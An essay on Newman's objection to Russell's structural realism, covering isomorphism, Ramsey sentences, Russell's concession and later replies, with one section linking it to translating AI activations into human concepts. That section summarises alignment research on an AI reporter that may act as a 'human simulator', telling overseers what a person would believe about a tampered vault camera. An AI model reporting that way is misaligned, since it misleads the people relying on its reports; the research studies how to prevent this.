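# Newman's objection and the triviality of purely structural mappings between ontologies

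## Structure, isomorphism and Russell's claim about what we can know

Newman's objection is an argument in the philosophy of science against the view that we can know the structure of something and nothing else about it. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman made it in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) against Bertrand Russell, who had held that physics gives us only structural knowledge of the world outside our minds. Newman argued that someone who knows only structure knows little more than how many things there are. Philosophers still debate the objection because views like Russell's keep coming back, mostly in accounts of what scientific theories tell us about things we cannot observe. Anyone who hopes to translate the internal states of an AI system into human concepts by matching patterns faces a version of the same difficulty. The dispute depends on a few simple definitions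 and on some easily missed habits in how people talk about "relations".

### Sameness of structure

Newman used a drawing to explain what it means for two things to have the same structure. Each person in a group is represented by a dot on a sheet of paper, and a line joins two dots whenever the two people are acquainted. The drawing has the same structure as the group, even though people are not like dots and being acquainted is not like being joined by a line.

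A system is a set of objects together with a relation among them. Two systems, a set A with relation R and a set B with relation S, have the same structure when we can pair the members of A one to one with the members of B, leaving none over, so that two members of A stand in R exactly when their partners stand in S. Such a pairing is an isomorphism. Structure, then, is the pattern in which relations hold among a set of objects, whatever the objects and relations are.

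The words "exactly when" are needed because, if we required only that acquainted people be mapped to joined dots, four people who don't know each other would match every drawing of four dots. They have no acquaintance for the mapping to preserve.

In Newman's example, A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, D knows A, and the other two pairs are strangers. The map of this society is four dots on a circle with neighbours joined, and Newman calls its structure cyclical. Another group of four might consist of three people who all know one another and a fourth who knows only one of them. This group also has four pairs of acquaintances, but one member has a single acquaintance, while everyone in the ring has two. No one-to-one pairing of the two groups can therefore preserve who knows whom, so their structures differ despite having the same number of people and links.

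There are 24 ways to pair the four people in the ring with the four dots of its map. Eight of them preserve every acquaintance and every lack of one, because turning the ring or flipping it over leaves the pattern unchanged. An isomorphism from a system to itself is called an automorphism. If an automorphism moves an object, we cannot distinguish that object from the one whose place it takes by structure alone. Someone who has only the unlabelled drawing knows that four people stand in a ring but cannot tell which dot is A.

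The definition also covers relations among more than two things. "Between" relates three things at a time, so a map of it would use triangles where the map of acquaintances uses lines. In *The Analysis of Matter*, the book that Newman was answering, Russell (1927) gives everyday examples of shared structure, including an accurate map and the region it covers, a phonetically spelled book and the sounds of someone reading it aloud, and a gramophone record and its music. He also explains that sameness of structure matters because relations with the same structure share all their logical properties, by which he means the properties that we can state without mentioning any particular relation. For example, "before" is transitive: if one event comes before another, and that one before a third, then the first comes before the third. We can state this condition in purely logical terms by replacing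 "before" with a variable, so transitivity is a logical property, and any relation isomorphic to "before" has it too.

Logicians of Russell's school treated a relation as a class, and Newman reports Russell's own definition of it as the class of all pairs (or triples, and so on) that satisfy some condition. Acquaintance in the ring is then the set of pairs of people who know each other, although we ordinarily think of it as something that goes on between people. Every set of pairs is a relation under this definition, because we can always write a condition that lists its members, such as "x is A and y is C, or x is D and y is B". A relation defined only by listing cases that have nothing else in common is a gerrymandered relation. Four people form 16 ordered pairs, counting each person paired with himself, and any selection of these pairs is a relation. There are therefore 2¹⁶, or 65,536,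 two-place relations among four people, and English has words for very few of them.

Russell and Newman agreed that a set has structure only with respect to relations among its members. Russell wrote that the notion of structure does not apply to classes, and Newman wrote that it is meaningless to speak of the structure of dots with no lines between them. Any claim about a set's structure therefore has to specify the relation.

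### What Russell thought we know

Russell came to the topic of structure through the study of perception. In place of the common-sense view that we are directly aware of the sun when we see it, he adopted an account from science. A process starts at the sun, crosses the intervening space, changes character at the eye and again in the optic nerve and brain, and ends in a percept, the event that we call seeing the sun. According to this causal theory of perception, we know our percepts directly and infer the sun as their cause. Russell did not invent the theory. He refers the reader to a chapter of C. D. Broad's *Perception, Physics, and Reality* (1914), which Bayne (2006), in *Commentary on "The Causal Theory of Perception"*, credits with influencing Russell's treatment of structure.

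Russell did not claim to prove that percepts have outside causes. He thought a world containing only what people perceive was consistent but very hard to believe in. When a gun goes off on a hilltop, for example, people hear it later the farther away they stand, however many listeners stand in between. This would be strange if nothing existed except the hearing, but it is natural if something travels across the space. Similarly, when a dictaphone and a man behind a curtain both record a conversation, their reports agree. Russell therefore assumed that different people's percepts of one object belong to a larger group of events, perhaps including some that nobody perceives, and that the whole group is arranged around a centre, which is where we say the object is.

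Russell's main principle for learning about events that nobody perceives is that where two percepts differ, their stimuli (the events just outside the sense organ) differ too. If I hear two notes at once, two physically different things have reached my ear. With this principle and an assumption of continuity in space and time, he thought we could learn a great deal about the structure of stimuli. For instance, the stimuli of notes of different pitch form a series in respect of "some character which corresponds causally with pitch". We know that the series exists and that its order matches the order we hear, but we do not know what the stimuli are like in themselves. Identifying the character as frequency of vibration does not tell us, because on Russell's view physics knows vibrations, too, only by their mathematical properties.

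Likewise, when we reason from what we see to what is out there, we may use blue's difference from red or yellow, but not its blueness. In Russell's example, if one person sees red wherever another sees green, and green wherever the other sees red, nobody can discover it and it does no harm, because the pattern of differences stays the same. If a person sees one colour where everyone else sees two, we can discover that, because a difference has disappeared.

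Russell allowed that percepts do not match their causes perfectly. A man half a mile away looks the same whether or not he is frowning, so several states of the man correspond to one appearance. Russell calls two systems "semi-similar" when the correlation between them is many-to-one in this way. We can still infer that different percepts have different causes, but not that indistinguishable percepts have exactly similar causes.

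Russell still concluded that our perceptions justify inferences about the structure of their causes and about nothing else, and that the right attitude to the physical world is "complete agnosticism as regards all but its mathematical properties". He considered time as a possible exception, since we ordinarily assume that the interval between two percepts is the same one that physics measures. But he decided that we infer time-intervals between percepts too, and so know only their logical or mathematical properties. Newman compares our position under this doctrine to that of a blind man being told about a picture.

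Taken alone, Russell's main principle, that different percepts have different stimuli, implies only that there are at least as many stimuli as percepts we can tell apart. The order among the stimuli comes from the further assumption that some character of theirs corresponds to pitch, and Russell leaves open which character that is. He also saw that structure by itself does not pick out matter. He observed that the only systems we know for certain to have the mathematical properties of the physical world consist of numbers, and that our reason for not taking matter to be a piece of arithmetic is its connection with perception. So, at least at this point in the book, Russell had something other than structure to draw on, though whether his official doctrine entitled him to it is a separate question.

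### Ramsey sentences

Much of the later debate uses a standard form for claims like "there is some character which corresponds with pitch". The form goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1929 paper "Theories" and relies on a distinction between observational terms, which get their meaning from what we can observe, and theoretical terms, which a theory introduces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* gives the example of "force", whose meaning depends on Isaac Newton's laws of motion together with laws about particular forces such as gravitation.

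Here is a theory in one line: one note sounds higher than another exactly when its cause vibrates faster than the other's cause. Write H for "sounds higher than", V for "vibrates faster than" and c(x) for the cause of note x:

∀x ∀y (H(x, y) ↔ V(c(x), c(y)))

"Sounds higher than" is observational and "vibrates faster than" is theoretical. (We can let "the cause of" keep its usual meaning, though a strict follower of Russell might have trouble explaining how we come by it.) To get the Ramsey sentence, replace the theoretical term with a variable R, and put "there is a relation R such that" in front:

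∃R ∀x ∀y (H(x, y) ↔ R(c(x), c(y)))

In words, there is some relation that holds between the causes of two notes exactly when the first sounds higher than the second. This is very nearly Russell's claim about pitch. In a theory with several theoretical terms, a separate variable replaces each one, and the observational vocabulary stays the same.

*Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II* reports that a number of philosophers have taken a theory's Ramsey sentence to give its whole cognitive content. This view appeals especially to philosophers with positivist leanings because it lets us remove theoretical words without defining them. However, the Ramsey sentence is weaker than the theory. If the causes of higher notes vibrate faster, then some relation or other lines up with pitch, but the existence of such a relation doesn't imply that the causes vibrate faster. A person could accept the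 Ramsey sentence and believe that the causes of higher notes are heavier, or hotter, and do not vibrate at all.

How much weaker it is depends on what counts as a relation. We check "There is a dog in the garden" by looking through the objects in the garden. A Ramsey sentence quantifies over relations, so to check it we need to know which relations there are. Suppose any set of pairs counts. Then, each time one note sounds higher than another, we can write down the pair of their causes. The resulting set of pairs is a relation, and it makes the Ramsey sentence true provided only that notes of different pitch never share a cause, which Russell's principle already guarantees. We can do this without finding out anything about the causes. Someone who takes "relation" in the ordinary sense, as something like vibrating faster or lying closer, will read the Ramsey sentence as a substantial claim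 about nature. If any set of pairs will do, asserting it commits us to much less, and Newman's argument relies on this difference.

### The question for AI systems

A system that learns to predict the world may have a different ontology from ours, meaning that its internal variables describe the world in terms of different objects, properties and relations. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to read human concepts off such variables. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts, for each plan it might carry out, what a camera in the vault will show. Under some plans a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the predicted picture looks fine. The variables from which the system computes the picture must still reflect the tampering somehow, and the problem is to get the system to report it. Christiano and colleagues hope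 for a "direct translator", which computes each human concept from the system's own variables. If the system has a variable for what is at each position in space, the function for "where is the diamond?" searches the positions and returns "inside the vault" or "out of the country". They worry that training will instead produce a "human simulator", which answers with what a person watching the video would believe. The two give the same answers on questions simple enough for people to label correctly. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, identifies the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

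A neural network computes in successive layers, each working on the results of earlier ones. An activation is the number that one unit in a layer produces for a given input. Activations do not come with labels such as "diamond", and Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* points out that, given an arbitrary program which predicts its sensory inputs well, we have no rule that leads from the program's representation to a statement about diamonds. One natural approach is to do as Newman's map-maker did and look for a translator that preserves structure, meaning a function from activations to human concepts such that relations among the concepts hold just where matching relations hold among the activations. The function would usually run many to one, like Russell's semi-similarity, since many arrangements of activations could all amount to "the diamond is in the vault". This approach is appealing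 because we would not need to know beforehand what any activation stands for. Christiano and colleagues instead start from questions to which people know the answers, and then look for ways to penalise the human simulator. The structural approach raises the same question as the notes. If any set of pairs of activation patterns may serve as a "matching relation", then the search for a structure-preserving translator starts to look a good deal like the search for R among the causes.

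## Newman's 1928 argument, premise by premise

Newman knew Russell's project well. Grattan-Guinness (2012), in *Logic, Topology and Physics*, recounts that he attended the Cambridge lectures of 1926 that became part of *The Analysis of Matter* and helped Russell with two of its chapters, on points and on the order of space-time. Once the book was out he criticised its account of perception, first in a talk to the Cambridge Moral Science Club in December 1927 and then in the journal *Mind* the following April. He found Russell's division between structure, which we can infer, and quality, which we cannot, "very attractive". His complaint was about the strict form of the doctrine, on which we know *nothing but* structure. The argument runs as follows:

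1. Of the world outside our perceptions, we know only the structure.
2. So all we can say about it is: "There is a relation R such that the world has structure W with respect to R."
3. Any collection with the right number of members has such a relation.
4. So all we know about the world is how many things it contains.

### From "only structure" to "some relation"

Premise 2 follows from premise 1 because saying which relation R is, for instance "happens just before", would require knowing something about the events besides the pattern they form. Premise 1 rules that out, so R has to stay a variable, and we can claim only that some relation fits the pattern.

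Newman considers whether Russell could specify R by naming it. In Russell's picture of the physical world, events near each other on the map are "causally continuous", which looks like a description of R. Newman replies that the name doesn't help. If "causally continuous" just means "related by whatever relation produces this map", we have learned nothing new. If it means more than that, we know something about the world that is not structural.

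Newman may have made Russell's claim weaker than it was, since Russell described the causes of notes by their correspondence with pitch, which we know directly. Hamilton raises this objection in *Russell and the Metaphysics of Neutral Monism*, a thesis defending Russell. He argues that we can single out the physical structure as the one that causes our percepts, much as a detective can talk about "whoever took the necklace" without having met the thief. In his view, the countless other relations among the same events are of no interest to us because they don't produce our experience.

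Newman could reply that the description singles something out only if "causes" already means something to us when we apply it to events that nobody perceives, in which case we know causation by more than its pattern. Hamilton also concedes that what we learn in this way is mostly about our percepts, and that we may still know only how many external events there are when we consider them by themselves.

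### Why any collection will do

Premise 3 is a piece of mathematics, and we can prove it in a few lines. Take a map with structure W, made of a set M of dots and the relation S, "joined by a line". Let A be any collection with as many members as M. To say that two sets have the same number of members is to say that we can pair them one to one with none left over, so there is a pairing f that gives each dot m an object f(m) in A. Now define a relation R on A by carrying S across the pairing:

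R(f(m), f(n)) exactly when S(m, n)

Every object in A is the partner of exactly one dot, so this rule determines, for any two objects, whether R holds between them. Since f maps joined dots to objects that stand in R and unjoined dots to objects that do not, it is an isomorphism. A therefore has structure W with respect to R. The proof uses no fact about the members of A except their number.

Let the objects be a spoon, a candle, a key and a teapot, and let W be the ring from Newman's example of four acquaintances, with dots 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a circle and neighbours joined. We pair the dots with the objects in that order. By the rule, R then holds between spoon and candle, candle and key, key and teapot, and teapot and spoon, but not between spoon and key or between candle and teapot. The four objects therefore form a ring under R. We can say what R is only by listing the pairs it holds between.

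The same four objects form other rings too. Because the ring has eight automorphisms, the 24 pairings of objects with dots give only three different ring-shaped relations. We can also carry over the pattern in which three members are all linked and the fourth is linked to only one of them, which gives twelve different relations. So the spoon, candle, key and teapot have the ring structure under one relation and the other structure under another, and learning that they have the first doesn't rule out the second. It rules out only a different number of objects, such as three or five, because they couldn't be paired one-to-one with the four dots. "There is a relation that makes a ring of these things" is therefore equivalent to "there are four of these things".

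Newman says that any collection can be "organised" to have structure W. Nobody has to arrange the objects, although the word may suggest otherwise. If every set of pairs is a relation, as it is under Russell's definition, R already exists.

The proof works for collections of any size, including infinite ones, for relations among three or more things, and for several relations at once. Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, give the modern statement that if a collection has as many members as a structure's domain, then there is a structure on the collection isomorphic to the first. They add that the result would fail if we required the relations to be in some sense "natural" or "physical", or if we fixed what the relations mean.

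Newman uses atoms to show how much Russell stood to lose. Nobody can perceive an atom, so Newman asks what it means to say that matter consists of them, and he explains it using the London Underground. The best way to describe its passages, halls and tubes is to give a plan of each station and then a map on which each station is a single dot. In this sense the Underground "consists of atoms", namely stations. This property is purely structural, and Newman thought that whether matter has it was a real question, to be settled by evidence. But if we may say only that *some* relation gives matter this structure, the question becomes trivial. A heap of sand with as many grains as the Underground has parts also consists of atoms in this sense, because we can define a relation on the grains that copies the one between the Underground's parts.

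### "Real" and "fictitious" relations

Newman saw only one way to resist the argument, which was to deny premise 3 by giving up or restricting Russell's definition of a relation. A relation made by listing cases hardly seems to be a relation at all, so Newman considers a defender of Russell who separates "real" relations from "fictitious" ones, whose only property is that they hold between the objects they hold between. The defender claims that the world has structure W with respect to a *real* relation, and that this is informative because a given collection need not have a real relation for every structure.

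Newman concedes that if we knew only that some objects exist, he could not prove that they have a real relation with a given structure. We could not even name them, because we would have no way to specify which object a name referred to. But Russell also claims to know that the events of the world have structure W. The map that displays W is made of things we can identify, such as dots on paper, and Newman proposes to give each event the name of its corresponding dot.

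Suppose there are four events, and that their names by this method are a, α, β and γ. Let W′ be a different structure, in which one member is related to each of the other three and those three are not related to one another. We can get W′ by listing: "x is a, and y is α or β or γ". That relation is fictitious. But the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" also sets up W′. The name of a is a Latin letter and the other three names are Greek, so the relation holds between a and each of the others and never between two of the others. It has a property besides holding where it does, because we could explain it to someone without listing a single case. So it is real, by the definition, and the four events have W′ with respect to a real relation as well as W. (Strictly, the alphabet relation runs in both directions and the list runs only from a. "x has a Latin name and y has a Greek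 one" matches the list exactly.)

Newman says that a similar device will work for any number of events and any structure, though he doesn't spell it out. For a small number of events, we can draw W′ on a sheet of paper with the events' names at the dots, and take the relation "their names are joined by a line on this sheet".

The naming step is the weakest part of this reply. If W is a ring, its automorphisms leave open which event is a. Newman can say that this doesn't matter, because he needs only some relation with structure W′, and the alphabet relation has that structure however we match the events with the dots. Still, one may doubt whether a letter refers to an event when nobody has been able to pick that event out. Hamilton offers a version without alphabets, in which each event has a property no other event has, such as being different from α, β and γ. Since this property is specified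 by naming the other events, the same doubt applies to it.

A defender is likely to reply that sharing an alphabet is a fact about our letters and not about the events. Newman grants that such relations may be trivial, but argues that they are not fictitious in the exact sense, so the exact distinction fails to exclude them. The defender could next exclude relations that depend on names, and then other kinds as they arise, but Newman thinks that any attempt to exclude the unwanted relations kind by kind "seems bound to fail", so the defender needs a single feature that all the wanted relations share.

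### "Important" and "trivial" relations

Newman considers importance as the mark, taking the notion from the opening chapter of Russell's book. Russell observes there that a system of abstract laws may be true of many different sets of objects. The theorems of geometry are true of points in space, and also of sets of real numbers, if each set of coordinates plays the part of a point. Russell calls the spatial interpretation the "important" one because it makes geometry part of physics. Perhaps, then, the world has structure W with respect to an important relation, and the alphabet relation is not important.

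Newman replies that the two cases are only superficially alike. In Russell's example, several collections might fit one structure, and we can tell them apart because only one involves our percepts. In the case of the external world, there is a single collection, the unperceived events, with several relations among its members, and we have to compare those relations to choose the important one.

This is easy with the spoon, candle, key and teapot. "Lies next to on the shelf" is a more important relation than one we made by listing, and we can say why, because we know what lying next to something is and what follows from it. But under premise 1, we know only the incidence of any candidate relation between unperceived events, meaning the pattern of cases in which it holds. Every candidate for R has the incidence that W prescribes, so we have no basis for ranking them. Importance would then have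 to be a basic, unanalysable quality of the world's constituents, which Newman calls absurd.

Hamilton adds a reason not to trust our first impressions about which relations are trivial. "x is red and y is white" looks like two separate facts, and we would not normally call it a relation. But the combination could have effects that neither half has alone, so we cannot rule out in advance that a relation of this kind is the one that shapes our experience.

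Newman's argument might be answered by a criterion for preferring one structure that doesn't depend on what the relations themselves are. *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* proposes a criterion based on time. The order in which we make observations gives one structure precedence, regardless of anyone's judgement of importance. But the criterion must apply to relations between unperceived events, since those are the ones in dispute, and an order among observations is in the first place an order among percepts.

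### Evidence that some structures are missing

Newman then gives two general conditions that a successful restriction to a favoured class of relations, C, would have to meet. First, C must apply to relations between unperceived events. Second, it must be impossible to prove by logic alone that, whatever structure we pick, some relation in C has that structure. The class of important relations fails the first condition because we have no way to apply "important" to events we don't perceive. The class of real relations fails the second because of the alphabet trick.

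Even if somebody found a class C that passed, Newman would require more. "Some relation in C gives the world structure W" is informative only if there are structures that no relation in C gives the world. It is not enough that logic does not guarantee a relation for every structure, because every structure might in fact have one. Newman wants evidence that some structures have none, and he says that our experience with collections of familiar things "would lead us to expect the reverse".

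He gives no example, but he clearly has ordinary relations in mind. The four household objects differ in weight, price, age, colour, material and position, and some were perhaps bought on the same day or belong to the same person. With so many relations to choose from, it is not hard to find a ring among the four objects.

His expectation is less convincing for large collections. Ten objects have 2¹⁰⁰ two-place relations, or roughly 10³⁰. Relabelling the objects can turn one relation into at most about 3.6 million others, so these relations have more than 10²³ different structures. If the favoured class has only a few thousand members, it lacks nearly all of those structures, and learning that it contains a particular one would tell us a great deal. But the defender then has to know that the favoured class is small, and Newman can fairly ask how someone who knows only the structure of the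 unperceived world could know that.

### Causal proximity and its price

Newman concluded that anyone who thinks we know more about the external world than its existence must admit that we grasp at least one relation directly. We have to understand what it means for two unperceived events to be "causally adjoined", that is, to happen near each other in space and time, or to overlap, or something of that sort. He calls this relation "causal proximity". On the amended theory, we know percepts by their qualities, but we know all other events only by the structure that causal proximity sets up among them.

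This restores content to Russell's doctrine because a claim about a definite relation can be false. Some relation makes a ring of the spoon, the candle, the key and the teapot wherever they are, but we have to look to find out whether they form a ring with respect to touching. Similarly, if we know what causal proximity is, we can't settle whether events cluster into atoms with respect to it by counting the events.

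Newman thought the repair had serious drawbacks. Russell had claimed to avoid the trouble with Herbert Spencer's "Unknowable", a reality behind appearances about which we can say nothing, by limiting his claims to structure, which has an exact definition. Causal proximity has no exact definition. We first meet it between percepts, and from these cases we must form a concept general enough to use inside the atom, where there are no percepts. Phenomenalism, the view that other people's mental states exist but events perceived by no one do not, has an advantage here. When phenomenalists say that other people's percepts exist, we know what kind of thing they mean because we have percepts ourselves.

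If we can know one non-structural thing about unperceived events directly, it is unclear why we could not know others. Newman says that this leaves the way open for an attack "from the idealist side", presumably from philosophers who hold that the world is mental and would like to say that we know that directly too. He adds that Russell would still have to show that the amended theory is true. He also suspects, from the later parts of *The Analysis of Matter*, that Russell had really wanted the amended theory.

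### Russell's letter

Russell wrote to Newman on 24 April 1928 that Newman had made it "entirely obvious" that Russell's statements about knowing only structure were "either false or trivial". Russell added that he was "somewhat ashamed at not having noticed the point for myself". He agreed that to say the world is susceptible of a certain structure is in effect to state only its cardinal number, the number of things in it.

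He added that he had never really meant that we know nothing but structure. He had always assumed that the events we perceive and the events we don't are continuous in space and time, and in particular that "co-punctuality" could hold between percepts and other events. He thought we could perceive this relation, which in *The Analysis of Matter* holds among five events that share a common region. A simpler relation, "compresence", holds between two events that overlap in space-time, as when we hear one note begin before another has stopped. So Russell kept the mathematics of premise 3 and gave up premise 1, as Newman's repair also does, and the relation he chose is close to Newman's causal proximity. He admitted that he had not worked out how far this would protect him from the objection, or how much less plausible it would make his system.

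Even archivists disagree about how much Russell conceded. The Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 78793* (2011) describes Russell as "convinced" that he is wrong about structure, while St John's College, Cambridge's *TLS from Petersfield* describes him as agreeing with some of the criticism and defending his opinions. The letter supports both descriptions, since Russell drops the doctrine as he had stated it and says he had held a different one all along.

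In *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, Landini (2018) argues that Russell conceded much less. He cites Russell's bracketed remark that the claim about number is not quite as trivial as it looks if, "as is not improbable", the number is finite. Landini thinks Russell meant "not finite". A well-ordering arranges things in a line so that every non-empty group of them has a first member. Any two well-orderings of the same finite number of things have the same structure, but well-orderings of an infinite collection can differ in structure. Russell's construction of points in space-time relies on well-ordering events and allows for infinitely many events. On this reading, Russell thought Newman's objection threatened only finite worlds and that his own theory already avoided it, and he never gave up structural realism.

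There are reasons to doubt this reading. Landini reports that the typed letter has no "not", although Russell corrected it by hand before signing. The remark also makes sense as it stands, because a claim that the universe contains a particular finite number of events would be contingent and very hard to establish. And Newman's proof needs only a one-to-one pairing, so it applies to infinite collections as well as finite ones and to structures that are not orderings. If Russell understood the objection as Landini suggests, he had an answer to a much weaker objection than Newman's.

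### What Russell did with the point later

The correspondence did not get much further. Grattan-Guinness, who printed all four letters, describes Newman's reply of May 1928 as mostly about the nature of logic. Russell invited Newman to visit for a talk, but the visit seems not to have happened then. In September, Newman sent a long letter that returned to his "chief grumble" about the theory of structure, and Russell apparently never answered it. Russell never published a reply either. In 1944, answering his critics in a volume about his philosophy, he said he was surprised that anyone could question the causal theory of perception.

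Russell does make the point in *Human Knowledge* (1948), without naming Newman. He writes that the relation which orders space-time must not be purely logical, "such as might be constructed in pure mathematics". If the relation comes from experience, he says, the statement that space-time has a certain geometry has substantial empirical content, "but if not, not". This is very nearly Newman's conclusion. Russell suggests that the relation is compresence or contiguity, as we know them from experience. For example, two parts of my body are contiguous if the feelings by which I locate a touch on each of them differ very little.

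Hamilton quotes William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman, who wrote that to their knowledge Russell never discussed the puzzle in his later work. They also wrote that he didn't explain how we could acquire the non-structural knowledge he now needed. The passage from 1948 shows that the first claim is too strong. Hamilton also rejects the second, since in his view we know compresence by experiencing it, and nothing about the relation prevents it from also holding between events we don't experience.

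But Hamilton argues that Russell's answer fails, for a reason that supports Newman's worry about stretching a relation from percepts to physics. Russell treats the compresence we experience as the same relation as overlap in space-time. Everything I experience at one moment is compresent with everything else I experience at that moment, so on Russell's construction my whole experience should occupy a single point of space-time, or a region too small to have parts. However, Russell also locates percepts by their causes, which puts what I see and what I hear in different parts of the brain, so they cannot share a single point. If Hamilton is right, the relation we know from experience is not the one that orders physical events, and we again know the physical relation only by its pattern.

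### Which premise each later reply denies

The proof behind premise 3 is correct as long as every set of pairs counts as a relation. The philosopher David Lewis holds that only some relations are "natural". Those who apply his idea to Newman's problem deny that a collection must have a *natural* relation for every structure compatible with its size. In his version of ontic structural realism, on which structure is what fundamentally exists, James Ladyman also denies that a relation is just the list of its cases.

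Others reject premise 2, that we can say only that there is a relation R. Hamilton does so when he identifies the relation by its effects on us. According to Frigg and Votsis, Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi propose that theories also specify which properties are connected by law, and that we lose this information if we write a theory only as a claim that certain relations exist.

Premise 1 has the most varied opponents. John Worrall and Elie Zahar defend epistemic structural realism, the view that we know only the structure of the unobservable world, but they keep the ordinary meanings of a theory's observational terms. They therefore deny that structure is *all* we know, so the objection applies to them only in the revised form that Demopoulos and Friedman gave it. Eilan (2013), in *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception*, rejects the theory of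 perception that led Russell to premise 1. She argues that Newman's objection threatens every causal theory of perception, because none can consistently allow that experience gives us knowledge of what mind-independent objects are like in themselves. She would rather treat experience as a relation to the objects themselves, so that we do not have to infer what they are like from their effects on us.

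## Four claims about structure, and which of them are trivial

Newman did not think that all talk of structure is empty. Directly after observing that any collection has some relation with any structure its size allows, Newman says that the only important statements about structure concern "the structure set up in A by a given, definite, relation". In English, both kinds of statement can come out as "the world has structure W", so people can easily defend one of them and then rely on the other. Two more claims come in when we compare one collection with another. The four are:

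1. Existence claim: some relation on this domain (the set of objects in question) has structure W.
2. Given-relation claim: this particular relation, which we specified beforehand, has structure W.
3. Matching claim: some one-to-one map matches the given relations of one domain with the given relations of another.
4. Uniqueness claim: exactly one map does so.

Newman's argument makes only the existence claim trivial. He illustrates the given-relation claim when he explains how Russell infers unperceived events from percepts. Suppose people find a large white screen on which a red pattern appears wherever they treat a small portion. If the red arcs look like parts of concentric circles, and the treated portions are a random sample, it is reasonable to infer that the circles continue across the rest of the screen. We know what red is and what it is for one spot to lie beside another, so treating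 one more patch could refute the inference. The corresponding existence claim is that *some* way of selecting spots on the screen gives concentric circles. That was true before anyone treated the screen, and would be true even if the screen had no pattern.

### Counting the possibilities for four people

Four people, A, B, C and D, form six pairs. If acquaintance is always mutual, each pair is either acquainted or not, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of acquaintance. Three of these are rings, just as there were three ways to arrange the spoon, candle, key and teapot in a ring.

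If we learn that acquaintance makes a ring of these people, we can exclude 61 of the 64 patterns. If all 64 were equally likely beforehand, we have gained log₂(64/3), or about 4.4 bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Learning which of the three rings it is would give us the remaining 1.6 bits.

Now suppose that A and B know each other and nobody else knows anybody, but we learn only that *some* relation among the four makes a ring. This is true, because the set of pairs A and B, B and C, C and D, and D and A is itself a relation, whoever knows whom. The existence claim is therefore true under all 64 patterns of acquaintance, so it excludes none of them and gives us 0 bits.

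There are 64 ways acquaintance might hold among four people. If any set of pairs is a relation, there are also 64 mutual relations among them. All 64 relations exist whatever the people are like, but which one is acquaintance depends on the people.

The existence claim does limit how many things there can be, but if it attributes the structure to only part of the world, it sets only a minimum. In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis (2003) states the theorem behind Newman's argument so that it covers any set with *at least* as many members as the structure requires. Such a set always has a relation that gives some part of it the structure. Among five people, for example, some relation makes a ring of four and leaves the fifth out.

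### Matching two domains

Let P, Q, R and S be four people in another town, and let the given relation among them be having worked together. The matching claim says that we can pair the two groups one to one so that acquaintances go to colleagues and strangers go to people who have never worked together. Some one-to-one pairing always exists because both groups have four members, but the claim also requires the pairing to respect two relations that we did not choose to suit it. If the acquaintances in the first group form a ring, the claim is true for only 3 of the 64 possible patterns in the second group, so we learn as much about the second group from it as from being told that its colleagues form a ring.

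Newman's drawing of dots and lines is a domain with a given relation, so the given-relation claim is a matching claim in which the other domain is a drawing. If each domain has several relations, we should also state which relation corresponds to which. If we know neither group's pattern, there are 64 × 64 = 4,096 combinations, and the two groups match in 556 of them, or about 14%. But if we may choose any relation on the second group, the matching claim becomes the existence claim and is true of all 4,096. The designer of a translator from an AI system's activations to human concepts faces the same choice between picking relations to produce a match and using relations given in advance.

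Suppose both groups are rings. As with the ring and its map, 8 of the 24 one-to-one maps preserve structure, so the matching claim is true and the uniqueness claim is false. If A, B, C, D go to P, Q, R, S in that order, rotating the ring gives a second structure-preserving map, to Q, R, S, P, and flipping it gives a third, to P, S, R, Q. Across the eight maps, A goes twice to each member of the other group, so we cannot tell from the match who A's counterpart is. We do still learn something about pairs, because A and C are strangers and all eight maps send them to two people who have never worked together.

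There are eight maps because two matching domains always have as many structure-preserving maps between them as either domain has automorphisms. If f is one such map, then applying an automorphism of the first domain and then f also gives one. Conversely, if f and g are both such maps, then applying f and then the inverse of g gives an automorphism of the first domain. The uniqueness claim is therefore true exactly when the domains match and neither has an automorphism other than the identity, the map that leaves everything in place.

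Symmetry makes a match more ambiguous, but it also makes the given-relation claim more informative:

| Pattern of acquaintance | Arrangements among four named people (of 64) | Information in the given-relation claim | Structure-preserving maps to a matching group (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows anybody | 1 | 6.0 bits | 24 |
| Ring | 3 | 4.4 bits | 8 |
| One person knows the other three, who are strangers to one another | 4 | 4.0 bits | 6 |
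| Three people all know one another, and one of them knows the fourth | 12 | 2.4 bits | 2 |

In each row, the number of arrangements times the number of maps is 24. There are 24 ways to put four named people into the places of a pattern, and two of these give the same arrangement when they differ by an automorphism. *Symmetries and Paraparticles as a Motivation for Structuralism* (2010) makes the same point about possible worlds. It calls a description that leaves out the names of objects a "structure description", and holds that such a description picks out a single model only if the model is fully symmetric. For example, "Nobody knows anybody" settles who knows whom without identifying any of the people.

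### When structure alone tells us who is who

Every pattern among four people has at least two automorphisms, so the uniqueness claim is false for any two groups of four with a mutual relation. In *Asymmetric Graphs* (1963), Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed that the same holds for five. (A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them.) With six people, the structure-preserving mapping can be unique. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cat all know one another, Ben knows Dan, Cat knows Eve, and Eve knows Fay. Only Ben and Cat have three acquaintances each, and of the two, only Ben has one who knows nobody else. This determines where Ben and Cat must be mapped, which in turn determines where the other four must be mapped. Of the 720 ways to map these six people onto a matching group, exactly one preserves structure. Erdős and Rényi's list implies that there are eight such structures on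 six points, which account for 5,760 of the 32,768 possible patterns, or about 18%.

Erdős and Rényi's main theorem is that if we choose a pattern of links on n points at random, with all patterns equally likely, the probability that it has an automorphism other than the identity goes to zero as n grows. We can see why for the simplest kind of automorphism, which swaps two points and leaves the rest in place. A swap preserves the pattern only if every other point is linked to both of them or neither. Among 1,000 points, that requires 998 coincidences, each with probability one half. There are only 499,500 pairs to try, so the chance that any swap works is negligible. Erdős and Rényi handle the more complicated rearrangements by counting them.

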